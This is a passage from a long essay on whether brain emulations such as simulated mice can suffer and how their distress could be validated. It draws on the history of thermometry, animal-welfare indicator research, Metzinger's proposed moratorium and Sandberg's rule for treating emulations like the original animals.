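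Stimulants gave false positives in the swim test because they reduced floating by making rats move more. A muscle relaxant could similarly smooth an emulated mouse's face without relieving any pain. Researchers could also check that a simulated painkiller reduces the grimace and leaves the mouse able to walk and chew.

NK1 blockers would be a useful test because their failure to relieve pain in people was a surprise. A simulated blocker should reduce signs of pain in an accurate mouse emulation but mostly fail to do so in an accurate human one. Modelers are unlikely to have accidentally tuned an emulation to reproduce that failure. If an emulated person with osteoarthritis stopped wincing after a dose of the NK1 blocker lanepitant, the emulation would probably be wrong somewhere in its pain circuits.

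Emulations have one advantage over animals here, which is that a tester could save the emulation's state, pinch the emulated mouse, then restore the state and pinch the mouse again with the simulated drug. This would compare the same mouse at the same moment. The tester could also confine the drug to the insula or the spinal cord, which is difficult in a living animal. If silencing only the emulated insula reduced the grimace but not the writhing, the emulation would have reproduced the 2010 result. An emulation whose reflex circuits directly drove its face would not reproduce it. Each run might hurt the emulation, though, and any harm would grow with the number of runs.

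These results alone would show that the sign responds in the emulation as it does in the animal, but not that it tracks a feeling. The swim test had considerable predictive success even while researchers misread what floating meant. Showing that a sign tracks a feeling requires construct validity, and the assumptions in Mason's table are harder to grant for an emulation. Her tests work in a new strain of mouse because it shares an evolved brain with the other strains. An emulation has only the parts of that brain that its modelers copied. Its avoidance reflects a bad feeling only if they copied whatever makes avoidance feel bad, and the same goes for its reactions to threats that endangered the animal's ancestors. To check one sign against another, testers need at least one that has already been validated in emulations, and none has been so far.

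Other ways of assessing welfare have the same problem. *Validating indicators of subjective animal welfare*, by the philosopher Heather Browning, separates signs that a feeling produces from conditions that cause the feeling, such as lack of food. Judging an emulation by its conditions would avoid the problem of a broken output channel, because nobody would need to see its tail move. But an empty simulated stomach would distress the emulation only if the path from the stomach to the feeling of hunger were intact. Browning's remedy for uncertain measures is to look for agreement among methods with different weaknesses, which would not help if one omission undermined them all. For example, a model without neuromodulation might give misleading results on all five of Mason's tests.

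This view therefore requires some evidence that the emulation is accurate, but less than the view that an accurate copy must come first. To use the grimace as a sign of pain, a tester would need to know that the emulation was accurate in the circuits that produce pain, the pathways to the face and the receptors for the test drugs, but she could tolerate errors in its vision or its memory for mazes. This would considerably help a laboratory that can't copy a whole brain accurately, provided the pain circuits can be checked separately from the rest.

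The hardest case is still the emulated mouse that cowers in its quiet cage. A tester could give it a simulated anti-anxiety drug and see whether it began to explore. If it did, and if the emulation's receptors and their effects were based on independent measurements, overactive fear circuits would be a reasonable diagnosis. If it did not, the tester would have to consider that the fear was real and that the error that caused it had also made the drug ineffective.

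## The view that the two can be calibrated against each other in rounds

On this view, neither the emulation nor the signs of distress have to be right at the start. Researchers begin with a rough emulated mouse and an imperfect sign of pain, use each to look for errors in the other, correct whichever seems to be at fault, and repeat the process. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this way of improving a measure and the theory behind it epistemic iteration. His main example, in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is the thermometer, which scientists learned to trust although they had no independent way to find out the temperature.

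### How scientists came to trust thermometers

A liquid thermometer shows only how far a liquid has expanded. Converting that into a temperature requires knowing how the liquid expands as it warms, and finding that out seems to require a thermometer. Suppose someone marks the freezing and boiling points of water on three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, and divides the space between the marks into a hundred equal degrees. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book. Philosophers call this circularity the problem of coordination. As Michel describes it in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, good measurement procedures and good theories each require the other.

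People first judged how hot things were by touch, which is unreliable. After one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cool to the first and warm to the second. Still, things that felt hotter usually made fluids expand more. McKilliam (2025) writes in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that the best explanation was a single cause, temperature, behind both the feeling and the expansion. That justified building thermoscopes, devices that show which of two things is hotter without giving a number. If a thermoscope agreed with touch in most cases, people could trust it over touch in the rest. They could also use it in boiling water, which nobody could safely touch.

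To put a numerical scale on thermoscopes, scientists needed fixed points, but the boiling point of water turned out to vary. In 1776, when the Royal Society appointed a committee on the subject, the boiling points marked on even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, after which the water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists thus discovered the problem with the boiling point using thermometers marked at that point, and they later found a steadier standard in the steam above boiling water at a set pressure.

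De Luc also tried to find out which thermometer liquid was best. He mixed hot and cold water, calculated how warm the mixture should be, and compared that with each thermometer's reading. At a calculated 40 degrees, on a scale where water boiled at 80, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, and the chemist John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption.

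In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers while assuming little more than that a thing cannot have two temperatures at once. He checked whether thermometers of the same kind still agreed when he varied something that should not matter. At 350°C by the air thermometer, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other.

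Regnault had shown that the air thermometer was consistent, but not that it was correct. His test could not have chosen between two kinds of thermometer that were each consistent but gave different readings from each other. The air thermometer also had a mercury thermometer inside it, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, although Regnault himself had discredited mercury. According to the NYU notes, this was defensible because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result.

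William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined an absolute scale of temperature from the theory of heat engines, and revised it after James Joule's work on energy. Experiments by Thomson and Joule connected the scale to real gases, which let physicists correct the gas thermometers they had started with. Granados Mateo stresses that no step in this history provided a final proof; the justification came afterwards, from the success of the corrections.

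### Browning's four steps

An animal's feelings also can't be measured directly. In *Validating indicators of subjective animal welfare*, Browning proposes a way of testing signs of feeling that resembles how thermometers were developed. She illustrates it with an experiment on goats by Elodie Briefer and colleagues.

1. Make a plausible starting assumption that links the hidden state to something observable. The experimenters assumed that goats feel worse when they can see food but cannot reach it.
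2. Test an indicator of the other causal type. The experimenters looked for changes in the goats' ears, calls and heart rate.
3. Repeat the test with a different starting assumption. They also isolated goats from their companions, on the assumption that isolation is unpleasant.
4. Use the indicators that survive to test others. The goat experiment did not go this far.

If a researcher starts with an assumption about a cause of the feeling, the other type of indicator is an effect of the feeling, and vice versa. She can change a cause and watch for the effect, but changing an effect teaches her little, since holding a goat's ears up would not improve its mood. Two effects may rise and fall together, but to make them do so she has to change something that causes the feeling, so she still needs an assumption about causes.

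Browning thinks welfare scientists often stop after the second step. They expose animals to something presumably stressful, record what changes, and use those changes as signs of stress from then on. If the presumption was wrong, the signs are wrong too. For example, a call that changes when a goat cannot reach its food might express only hunger. If the call also changes when the goat is alone and well fed, distress is a better explanation than hunger.

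Repeating the rounds helps only if the two assumptions could fail for different reasons. Researchers use the terms triangulation and robustness for testing one claim by several methods that do not share the same doubtful assumptions. Browning takes the reasoning from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who warned against long chains of inference. In a chain of ten steps, each 95 percent reliable, all ten hold only about 60 percent of the time. Adding separate lines of evidence instead makes a conclusion more reliable, because an error in one does not undermine the others. Browning holds that these lines may share some assumptions, but not the doubtful ones. For example, a frustrated goat and a lonely goat are both agitated, so a sign that detects only agitation would pass tests on both.

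### One round with an emulated mouse

Browning's method is for living animals. With an emulation, researchers also have to decide after each failed test whether to change the indicator or the model. For example, they might want to use the mouse grimace scale on an emulated mouse that has passed fidelity tests on movement and maze learning.

The researchers start by assuming that dilute acid in the abdomen hurts a mouse, and that the same nerve signals would hurt a faithful copy. Before looking at the emulated mouse's face, they compare the firing of its abdominal nerves with recordings from living mice given the acid. The simulated nerves fire half as often as the real ones. They revise the model, because the mismatch is in the nerves and doesn't depend on anyone's scoring of mouse faces.

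With the nerves corrected, the emulated mouse writhes but its face stays slack. The grimace scale could be at fault, but it has worked well in living mice given the same acid, so the researchers suspect the model first. The emulated mouse's face moves normally when it sniffs. But its insula, which living mice seem to need for the grimace, is silent, although acid activates the insula in the living mice they have recorded. The researchers adjust the connections to the insula until its activity matches those recordings. They use no data on faces to do this, so it is evidence for the model when the emulated mouse then grimaces.

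Next they repeat the test with an inflamed paw, which sends its signals along different nerves, and the emulated mouse grimaces again. As a control, they also run the emulation without any injury, and it scores as being in pain while it dozes because its eyes narrow. The researchers check uninjured living mice and find that their eyes also narrow when they doze. This time they revise the indicator to score only animals that are fully awake, because changing the model would have made it less like a real mouse. If the living mice had kept their eyes wide open, the researchers would have revised the model.

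Finally, the researchers use the corrected grimace to test a possible new sign of distress, a pattern of activity in the insula. The pattern grows stronger with the grimace in both the emulation and living mice. It also appears after a very brief pinch, which does not make a living mouse grimace. The researchers therefore stop treating a calm face as a sign that a pinch was painless, and they add the pattern to the fidelity tests for their next emulation. Their standards for both fidelity and distress have improved, and the tail pinch, which at first gave the two observers no evidence, is now somewhat more informative.

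Every decision in this example depended on checking a living mouse again. If the researchers had compared the emulation only with the grimace scale, they could have removed each disagreement by changing either one, and the resulting agreement would not have validated either. A sensible rule is that each revision needs some evidence besides the disagreement it removes.

The rule is hard to apply to the emulated mouse that cowers in its quiet cage, because no living mouse is in the same state. Researchers would have to use signs of fear outside the range in which they had checked them, as scientists did with thermometers at temperatures they could not feel. Claude Pouillet, for example, measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. None was fully trustworthy at such temperatures, but their readings converged at around −40°C. It is doubtful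 that an emulated mouse could provide signs of fear as independent of one another as Pouillet's instruments were.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Michel shows how two measures can support each other even when neither measures what it is meant to measure. He distinguishes inaccurate measures from invalid ones. A thermometer is inaccurate if its temperatures are slightly off, and invalid if it measures something else, such as its distance from the Eiffel Tower.

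Michel's target is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which people rate how clearly they saw an image, from no experience, through a brief glimpse and an almost clear image, to a clear one. Researchers use it to measure how conscious people are of the image. The ratings rise with people's accuracy at telling images apart, but Michel argues that this apparent confirmation has a simpler explanation. A sharper, more intense picture in the visual system makes people both better at the task and more likely to call the image clear, even if they are no more conscious of it.

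The mistake, if it is one, affects which brain signal researchers link to consciousness. Several studies found that the ratings correlate with a signal that peaks about 200 milliseconds after the image appears, and some researchers took this as evidence that the signal correlates with consciousness. If Michel is right, the earlier signal may correlate only with clarity, and a later one, at about 300 milliseconds, could still be the one that correlates with consciousness.

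The same could happen with the emulated mouse. A larger dose of acid makes the nerves fire faster, and the mouse may writhe and grimace more and have a faster heartbeat. These signs would agree with one another even if they all measured only the strength of the harmful signal.

To deal with this, researchers need cases in which the strength of the signal doesn't match the strength of the feeling. The mice with a damaged insula, which grimaced less but still writhed, are one candidate, but they show only that the two signs have different causes. To conclude that the grimace is the better sign of feeling, researchers rely on evidence about the human insula, which comes from people who can say how bad their pain is. Human testimony is therefore the starting standard for the rounds, as touch was for thermometers, but it has to be extended from humans to mice and then from mice to emulated mice.

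### Where the rounds begin

McKilliam doubts that iteration will work as well for consciousness as it did for heat. Scientists who began with different ideas about temperature could expect to reach the same answer, because there was one thing to find. There seem to be several things to find around consciousness, including making information available to the whole brain, monitoring one's own states, and processing sensory information. Researchers who weight the evidence differently at the start may each arrive at a different one.

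He illustrates this with an analogy that Chang suggested, Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero. One guesses a value, follows the slope of the curve at that point down to zero, and uses the result as the next guess. For the curve *x*² − 4, the rule is

next guess = (*x* + 4/*x*) / 2

Starting from 1, the guesses go 2.5, 2.05, 2.0006 and on towards 2. Starting from −1, they are the same numbers with minus signs, and they approach −2. Both sequences converge quickly, and you couldn't tell from either one that there is another answer.

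McKilliam's real example is blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in an area of their visual field, yet guess well above chance about what is there. Michel trusts their reports and concludes that good guessing is a poor guide to consciousness in this case. The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks these people see dimly and are cautious about reporting it. Michel has argued elsewhere that researchers can treat both reports and performance as fallible and use each to correct the other, but he and Phillips weight them differently, so they would make corrections in different directions.

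Calibrating emulated mice in rounds could give different results depending on which sign of distress a laboratory starts with. A laboratory that started with writhing would perfect the emulation's spinal cord, which may be all that writhing needs, and keep whichever signs went along with it. One that started with grimacing would work on the insula. After many rounds, each laboratory might have a model and a set of signs that agree very well, but only the second laboratory's would have much to do with feeling.

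McKilliam speculates that researchers may agree more than it seems about starting from people's own judgments of their experience. This is plausible for pain, since few would trust a reflex over a person who says that nothing hurts. The agreement is less useful for mice, which can't report their experience.

McKilliam thinks that skipping the rounds and relying on a theory of which physical processes produce feeling faces similar trouble. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when it is available across the whole mind for reasoning, memory and action, but the theory does not settle whether a snail's nervous system is connected widely enough. Experiments that could decide between rival theories would have to use cases where the presence of consciousness is in doubt, such as an emulated mouse, and each side would reasonably use its own theory to interpret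 the result.

### Beyond the agreed cases

Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, are more hopeful about iteration. They propose validating tests first in people who everyone agrees are conscious, then in neighboring groups such as sleeping or sedated people and patients with brain injuries, and only later in animals and machines. At each stage, researchers check which tests still agree and adjust their confidence in each one, even for groups already covered. If a test fails in patients, for example, researchers may trust it less in healthy people. Bayne and colleagues accept that this is circular but think the circle can be virtuous, because the tests and the theory improve together.

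They also warn that a test may work in one population and not in another. Following a command is good evidence of consciousness in a brain-injured patient but poor evidence in an AI system. Researchers can also check tests on patients against whether the patients recover. One of these tests sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures how complex the response is. In *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, Negro and Mudrik think this test now owes its standing more to its success at predicting recovery than to the theory behind it. An emulated mouse has no comparable recovery to check a test against.

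It is also unclear when researchers should apply the tests to emulations. Bayne and colleagues note that measuring a group's closeness to the agreed cases by behavior, brain function, physiology or evolutionary descent gives different results. An emulated mouse is close to a living mouse in its wiring, and perhaps its behavior, but very far from it in what it is made of. The fidelity tests are supposed to establish how close it is in brain function, so an early emulation might belong much further from the mouse than its designers believed.

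Another difficulty, according to Negro and Mudrik, is that intuitions affect which tests people accept. The worm *C. elegans* passes one proposed test of animal consciousness, in which an animal weighs a reward against something harmful. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine concluded that the test was invalid because she thought a worm was too simple to be conscious. This reasoning assumes the answer that the test was meant to provide. Negro and Mudrik would use intuitions only in clear cases, such as healthy adults, who are conscious, and shoes, which are not. People's intuitions about an emulated mouse differ widely, so they would carry almost no weight.

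Negro and Mudrik recommend moving from clear cases to unclear ones by looking for a mapping between the two systems that preserves structure and includes the properties that explain consciousness or that consciousness explains. They compare this with the discovery of sound waves by analogy with water waves. An accurate emulation seems an ideal candidate, since emulations are made to preserve structure. But critics who think that feeling depends on the physical material of neurons would object that the mapping leaves out the property that matters. Bayne and colleagues respond to a similar objection, that consciousness may take a fundamentally different form in other kinds of system. They reply that there is not yet evidence of several forms, and that any method has to begin with the cases people agree on. This is a fair defense of starting with humans, but it doesn't show that calibration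 in rounds can be extended to software.

### Many signs, one model

Triangulation requires separate lines of evidence, but an emulated mouse's signs of pain all come from one fitted model. Suppose researchers look for a grimace, a faster heartbeat and avoidance of the place where the injury happened, and each sign appears in nine out of ten emulations in pain and three out of ten without pain. If the signs' errors are independent, seeing all three multiplies the odds of pain by 27. The first observer, who started at two to one, would reach 54 to one, and the second, who started at one to two, would reach 13.5 to one.

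Now suppose that the three false signs always come from the same mistake, a pain pathway that the modelers have made too strong, and that the three true signs also always appear together. Seeing all three then multiplies the odds only by three, the same as seeing one. The first observer reaches six to one and the second 1.5 to one. A real emulation would probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and the researchers would need to know where.

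Researchers could learn something from a version of Regnault's test. They could use one mouse's data to build several emulations that differ only in choices the data do not settle, such as how many segments to divide a neuron into, and give each the simulated acid. If some grimaced and others did not, the grimace would depend on the modelers' choices, as the readings of Regnault's mercury thermometers depended on their glass. The test needs no assumption about what hurts. It would miss errors shared by all the emulations, such as missing neuromodulators, so the researchers should also vary the mouse, the recording method and the team. The best evidence would come from outside the fitted model, such as images of the nerve fibers between the insula and the neurons that control the face, because adjusting the model's parameters cannot change it.

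Calibrating two measures against each other in rounds can also leave them with a shared error. In the late eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, and their results agreed with each other but not with his. According to the NYU notes, Chang judges that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement. The critics were right that his temperatures were too high, but agreement alone could not have guaranteed it.

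The forced swim test could have led an emulation project into such an error. A laboratory that took floating as a sign of despair could have adjusted an emulated rat until it floated like a living one, confirmed the sign with the tail suspension test, and used both tests to judge its next emulation. Each round would have strengthened the mistake. Evidence against the interpretation came from experiments that did not depend on it, such as the two-hour swims. A laboratory working in rounds would therefore benefit from setting aside some findings about living animals, never using them to adjust the model or the indicators, and periodically checking whether the emulation reproduces them.

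Calibrating in rounds would also need patience. In thermometry, seventy-one years passed between the appointment of the Royal Society's committee and the publication of Regnault's results. Unlike a thermometer, an emulated mouse might suffer in the meantime, and the risk would be hardest to judge in the early rounds, when the emulations were crudest and the signs of distress least reliable.

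## The view that protection should not wait for validation

On this view, a laboratory that cannot tell whether its emulated mouse is in distress should not pinch the mouse's tail to find out. Checking fidelity, carrying over tests from animals and calibrating in rounds could each take decades, and in the meantime someone has to decide how to treat the emulations already running. Proponents argue that it is worse to hurt an emulation that can feel, perhaps thousands of times, than to waste money and delay some research by protecting one that feels nothing.

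Emulations may well arrive before the means of validating them. Zanichelli and colleagues think that researchers could faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Hobbyists are already experimenting with simulated flies without waiting for faithful emulations. Google Research and its partners released the wiring of a male fly's central nervous system on September 3, 2026, and *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) recounts that hundreds of demonstrations built on simulated flies appeared within weeks. One put a fly on a computer desktop and another connected one to Super Mario 64. Webb thinks the flies are unlikely to be sentient and would not want the experiments to stop, but he has "a nagging feeling of wrongness" about them.

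Medicine has already made the more harmful mistake, which is to assume that a being feels no pain when it does. Weir reports in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* that before the 1980s surgeons commonly operated on newborns without anesthesia, partly because they assumed that babies felt no meaningful pain. The practice changed in 1987, after mothers had campaigned against it and researchers had found stress hormones and brain activity that pointed to pain. But this case only partly supports protecting emulations before validation. Physiological evidence helped to end the practice, and doctors could expect an anesthetic to work in a baby much as it does in an adult, whereas nobody can assume that a simulated anesthetic will work in an emulation.

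### Sandberg's rule of assumption

Sandberg's rule is to treat an emulation as one would treat the original animal or person. It rests on an assumption, which BioEdge quotes, that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original. Someone applying the rule only has to know how people ought to treat the original, and doesn't have to interpret possible signs of distress, such as a twitching tail, or define suffering. A reader of Sandberg's draft complained, in the online discussion *Ethics of brain emulation*, that it never defined suffering.

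This can be a low standard. Laboratory rules place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates, so they would give an emulated fly almost no protection. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals researchers use most, so an emulated mouse treated like a living one would get no protection from that act. The rule is also based on the original's capacities, and an emulation might suffer in ways the original could not. Sandberg himself told Ars Technica that software might experience something even worse than suffering. A keeper who followed the rule exactly would see no problem with the quiet cage in which the emulated mouse cowers, because the same cage would not distress the original.

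Sandberg's exception for emulations whose internal activity is unlike the real animal's is itself a fidelity test. It makes sense for a model too crude to resemble any brain, but it would withdraw protection from a mostly accurate model because of errors that might be causing terror. Sandberg seems aware of this problem. He said that activity resembling an epileptic seizure might also suggest that there was no consciousness, but that this was getting closer to something worrisome. A safer rule would treat strange activity as a reason to stop running the model, not as permission to do anything with it.

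Sandberg also suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, which he thinks could be much better than real ones because a programmer can simply leave out the signals that correspond to pain. He suggests improving the animals' surroundings too, since a virtual world might be too boring, as he said in a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* He told Live Science that we would have a duty of care to early human emulations with brain damage. If it is wrong to let a brain-damaged person die, it may be wrong to switch off the emulation, and Sandberg's paper, quoted by MercatorNet, warns that this could leave a large number of emulated "patients".

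### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious experience in artificial systems or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Artificial suffering could be enormous and irreversible, because conscious machines might one day far outnumber people. Nobody can calculate this risk, since there is no good theory of consciousness, and none of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware. He thinks it is unethical to run an incalculable risk of that size.

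Metzinger writes mainly about AI, but his wording seems to cover many emulation projects. A team that tries to copy everything in a mouse's brain that produces its behavior knowingly risks copying its capacity to suffer, unless the team has good reason to think that software cannot feel. In an older comparison, which Gizmodo quotes, he imagined someone asking for money to engineer infants with cognitive and emotional deficits for research, and said that the first conscious machines could be just like those infants. This comparison fits emulations even better, because the first mouse emulations would be copies with parts missing.

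Metzinger wants research on artificial suffering to continue during the ban, so that governments could loosen, extend or repeal it before 2050. As a start, he lists four conditions that he thinks any suffering system must meet. The system must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself. States with a negative value must become part of that self-model. The system must also be unable to experience those states as mere representations, so that it can't distance itself from them. If he is right, an engineer could prevent suffering by blocking any one of these conditions.

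Removing one of Metzinger's four conditions for suffering is a more promising idea for someone designing an AI from scratch than for someone copying a mouse. If mice suffer, and Metzinger is right, their brains meet all four conditions, and an accurate emulation will too. Removing one means deliberately making the copy less accurate, at a place in the brain that nobody has identified. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) also raises doubts about whether the useful functions of pain can be kept without the suffering. Anyone who tried this on an emulated mouse would want to check that it had worked, and would need a sign of distress calibrated on mice with the same alteration.

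Metzinger warns that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first creates it. Calibrating emulations and signs of distress in rounds carries this risk, because each round involves hurting something that may be able to feel.

### Who would look after an emulated mouse

Chomanski argues that even if researchers always knew about emulations' suffering and could limit it, something would still be wrong, because emulations would be extremely vulnerable. He borrows a definition on which one being is vulnerable to another if only the other can provide something it needs to flourish, and is free to withhold it. An emulation needs its hardware, its data and its whole world, and whoever runs it can change, erase or copy any of these. Small children depend on adults nearly as much, but their dependence ends as they grow up.

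Chomanski tests whether it is acceptable to create such a being by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child. The child would carry an implant that lets one man, Balthasar, alter its moods or kill it at any time. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept the offer in a world where everyone is reliably just, but must refuse it in a world where people enjoy cruelty. In the real world, he thinks the answer depends on whether institutions give people like Balthasar selfish reasons to behave well.

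Chomanski doubts the obvious institutions for protecting emulations, which are licenses for creating them, monitoring and punishment. Interest groups could capture the licensing. Several studies have found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and researchers lack workable criteria for judging whether ethics review boards protect anyone. He also rejects a ban, which would give up the benefits of emulation and could encourage black markets. He suggests that human emulations could earn money and hire competing protection agencies. Emulated mice can't do that, so he would let other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give those people a financial interest in finding abused mice, and suggests that liability insurers might restrain that incentive.

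A court would have to decide whether the emulated mouse had suffered, and would face the circularity problem. The plaintiff would point to a grimace, and the defendant would reply that the model was inaccurate. The law could avoid this by defining abuse by what the keeper did. Inspectors could then check computer logs to see whether she ran the acid test four hundred times, without knowing what any mouse felt.

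### Precautions that depend on fidelity

Some precautions protect an emulation only if it responds to them as the original would. Others work by reducing how much happens to it.

| Precaution | Does it need an accurate copy? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated painkiller | Yes, in the drug's receptors and the affective circuits | It relaxes the face and leaves the pain |
| Leaving out pain signals | Yes, in where pain arises | Fear or hunger remains, or a faulty circuit produces distress without any signal |
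| Gentler cage | Yes, in how the senses affect feeling | The mouse cowers anyway |
| Rest between tests | Yes, in how fear subsides | The fear lasts through the rest |
| No pinches, acid or other harmful input | Mostly not | A faulty copy may find ordinary sounds painful |
| Shorter runs | No | A fast computer fits days of simulated time into seconds |
| Fewer runs | No | The remaining runs may still hurt |
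| No runs | No | Researchers use living mice instead |

Simulated drugs are the least reliable of these protections. An earlier example used simulated morphine to test a sign of pain, but the drug itself needs testing, so it is a poor safeguard. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, expects that altering emulation software to mimic drugs or surgery would leave most emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill. He was discussing experiments on human emulations, but a keeper who adjusted a mouse's simulated chemistry out of kindness could do the same damage.

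Giving the emulated mouse a rest is also different from stopping the program completely. While the computer calculates nothing, the mouse presumably feels nothing, however inaccurate the emulation is. But when the program resumes, the mouse will be as frightened as it was when the program stopped.

A simple formula shows why reducing the runs is more dependable:

expected distress = *n* × *t* × *p* × *s*

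Here *n* is the number of runs, *t* the simulated length of each, *p* the probability that the emulation is in distress during them, and *s* how severe the distress would be. The two observers of the tail pinch put *p* at 67 and 33 percent, but they can still agree that halving *n* halves the expected distress. A painkiller reduces *s* by an amount that depends on the emulation's fidelity. If it relieves all distress in nine out of ten accurate emulations but only two out of ten crude ones, it removes 90 percent of the expected distress in accurate emulations but only 20 percent in crude ones, where strange forms of distress are most likely.

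The length *t* has to be measured in simulated time. According to Ars Technica's article, software brains might run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, one second of computing would simulate more than eleven days of a mouse's life.

Fewer runs also mean slower learning, because the save-and-restore experiments that could show whether morphine relieves an emulated mouse's pain require many runs, some of them painful. A laboratory could reduce this conflict between protection and learning by doing all the tests that involve no harmful input first, and giving harmful input only to emulations that pass them.

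### Objections to protecting first

Some critics think unvalidated signs of distress deserve little weight. The fly demonstrations are their best example. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* describes a simulated fly that plays the shooting game Doom. When its character is hit, the program sends a signal to two neurons linked to dopamine as a simplified punishment. The newspaper says that no conscious fly is trapped in the machine. It compares the connectome to a subway map, which shows the lines and stations but not who is on the trains. The connectome omits hunger, hormones and changing electrical and chemical activity, and the programmers decide what counts as a punishment. These are good reasons not to assume that the "punished" fly suffers. They have less force against Sandberg's rule, which relies on what the original can feel and would apply equally to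 an emulation that showed no signs at all.

The substrate objection goes further. Its holders share Mandelbaum's worry that consciousness may depend on the hardware of neurons. In *Everything and More*, he examines the hope that a functional copy of a brain would have all its psychological features. If feeling requires the exchange between electrical and chemical signals, reproducing which neurons fire would not be enough, and an emulation would have to copy much finer detail to have any chance of feeling. According to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a broader position in a prize-winning essay, arguing that consciousness is a property of living systems and not of computation. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, argues that software can never be sentient because people can copy, pause and reset it, while a living creature's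 experience is irreversible. Belrose is writing about AI, but emulations share these features, and the tester who restores a saved mouse depends on them.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) says that Metzinger's argument, as he formulated it, is unsound because it rests on a category error. If the error is ascribing suffering to the wrong kind of thing, the objection assumes that this kind of thing cannot suffer, which Metzinger says is an open question.

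Someone who is fairly sure of the substrate objection still has reason for caution. If she is 90 percent sure that software cannot feel, and otherwise shares the first observer's odds, she still puts the probability of distress at about 1 in 15. If she runs the same emulation a thousand times, there is a 1-in-15 chance, by her own estimate, that all thousand runs involve distress.

The strongest practical objection is that emulations could spare living animals. Sandberg himself has described the emulation as the ideal lab animal, according to IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015). Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that researchers could run at least some experiments, including in mental health research, digitally before trying them in living creatures. A moratorium would move those experiments back to living mice, which almost everyone agrees can suffer.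 If the odds that an emulation can suffer are 1 in 15, and its distress would be as severe and last as long as a mouse's, then replacing a living mouse with an emulation is better as long as it takes fewer than about fifteen runs. But computer runs are cheap, and a laboratory that would have used twenty mice might run its emulation twenty thousand times.

The benefit also depends on the experiment's purpose. Researchers studying vision could leave out the emulation's pain signals and lose little, but researchers testing painkillers need an emulation that is accurate in the circuits that would make it suffer. They also can't give it a painkiller to relieve its suffering without spoiling the comparison.

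### What would change minds

Those who would protect emulations before validating them could relax their precautions if they learned that a model had no affective circuits. The wiring alone is enough to show this for a simulated block of visual cortex with no body. Sandberg would also relax precautions if the model's activity looked nothing like the animal's. Metzinger would need a theory of suffering that applies to any hardware and shows that the model lacks at least one of his conditions for suffering.

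Critics who discount unvalidated signs should take them more seriously if an emulated mouse grimaced when pinched, even though nobody had fitted its facial movements to those of mice in pain. That result would not persuade people who hold the substrate objection, because they expect a good copy to grimace and feel nothing. It is hard to think of an experiment that would. Suppose surgeons could replace the chemical step at a woman's synapses with an electronic one that passed on the same signals. Her speech depends on which neurons fire, so she would report that nothing had changed whether or not she still felt anything.

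People whose main concern is living animals have an easier question to answer. They would need to know how many animals an emulation actually replaces and how many runs it takes to replace each one, and laboratories can count both.

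## Whether the same output can come from different inner states

The four views differ first on what a match in output proves. Suppose an emulated mouse moves as the living mouse did, and the neurons that researchers recorded fire the same way in the emulation. If only one set of inner workings could produce that match, the researchers could infer everything else, including what happens in the affective circuits. They would then have little left to check before using the grimace scale on the emulation.

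Many different parameter settings can produce the same output, which neuroscientists call parameter degeneracy. Bernard (2023), in *Brain’s Best Kept Secret*, compares it to the square root of 4, which can be 2 or −2. If an imprecise machine returns 2.01, 1.99, −2.08 and so on, the average is near 0, which is not a square root of 4. Similarly, modelers who fill in an emulation's missing parameters with averages from many mice could end up with a combination that no working mouse has.

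### Twenty million stomach rhythms

The best-known demonstration that different inner states can produce the same output comes from a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. They fire in bursts, in a fixed order that repeats every second or two. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to a model with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, ranging from zero to almost enough to set the receiving neuron's voltage. They also gave each neuron five or six versions, which differed in their ion channels, the proteins that let electric current through the cell's membrane. Then they simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

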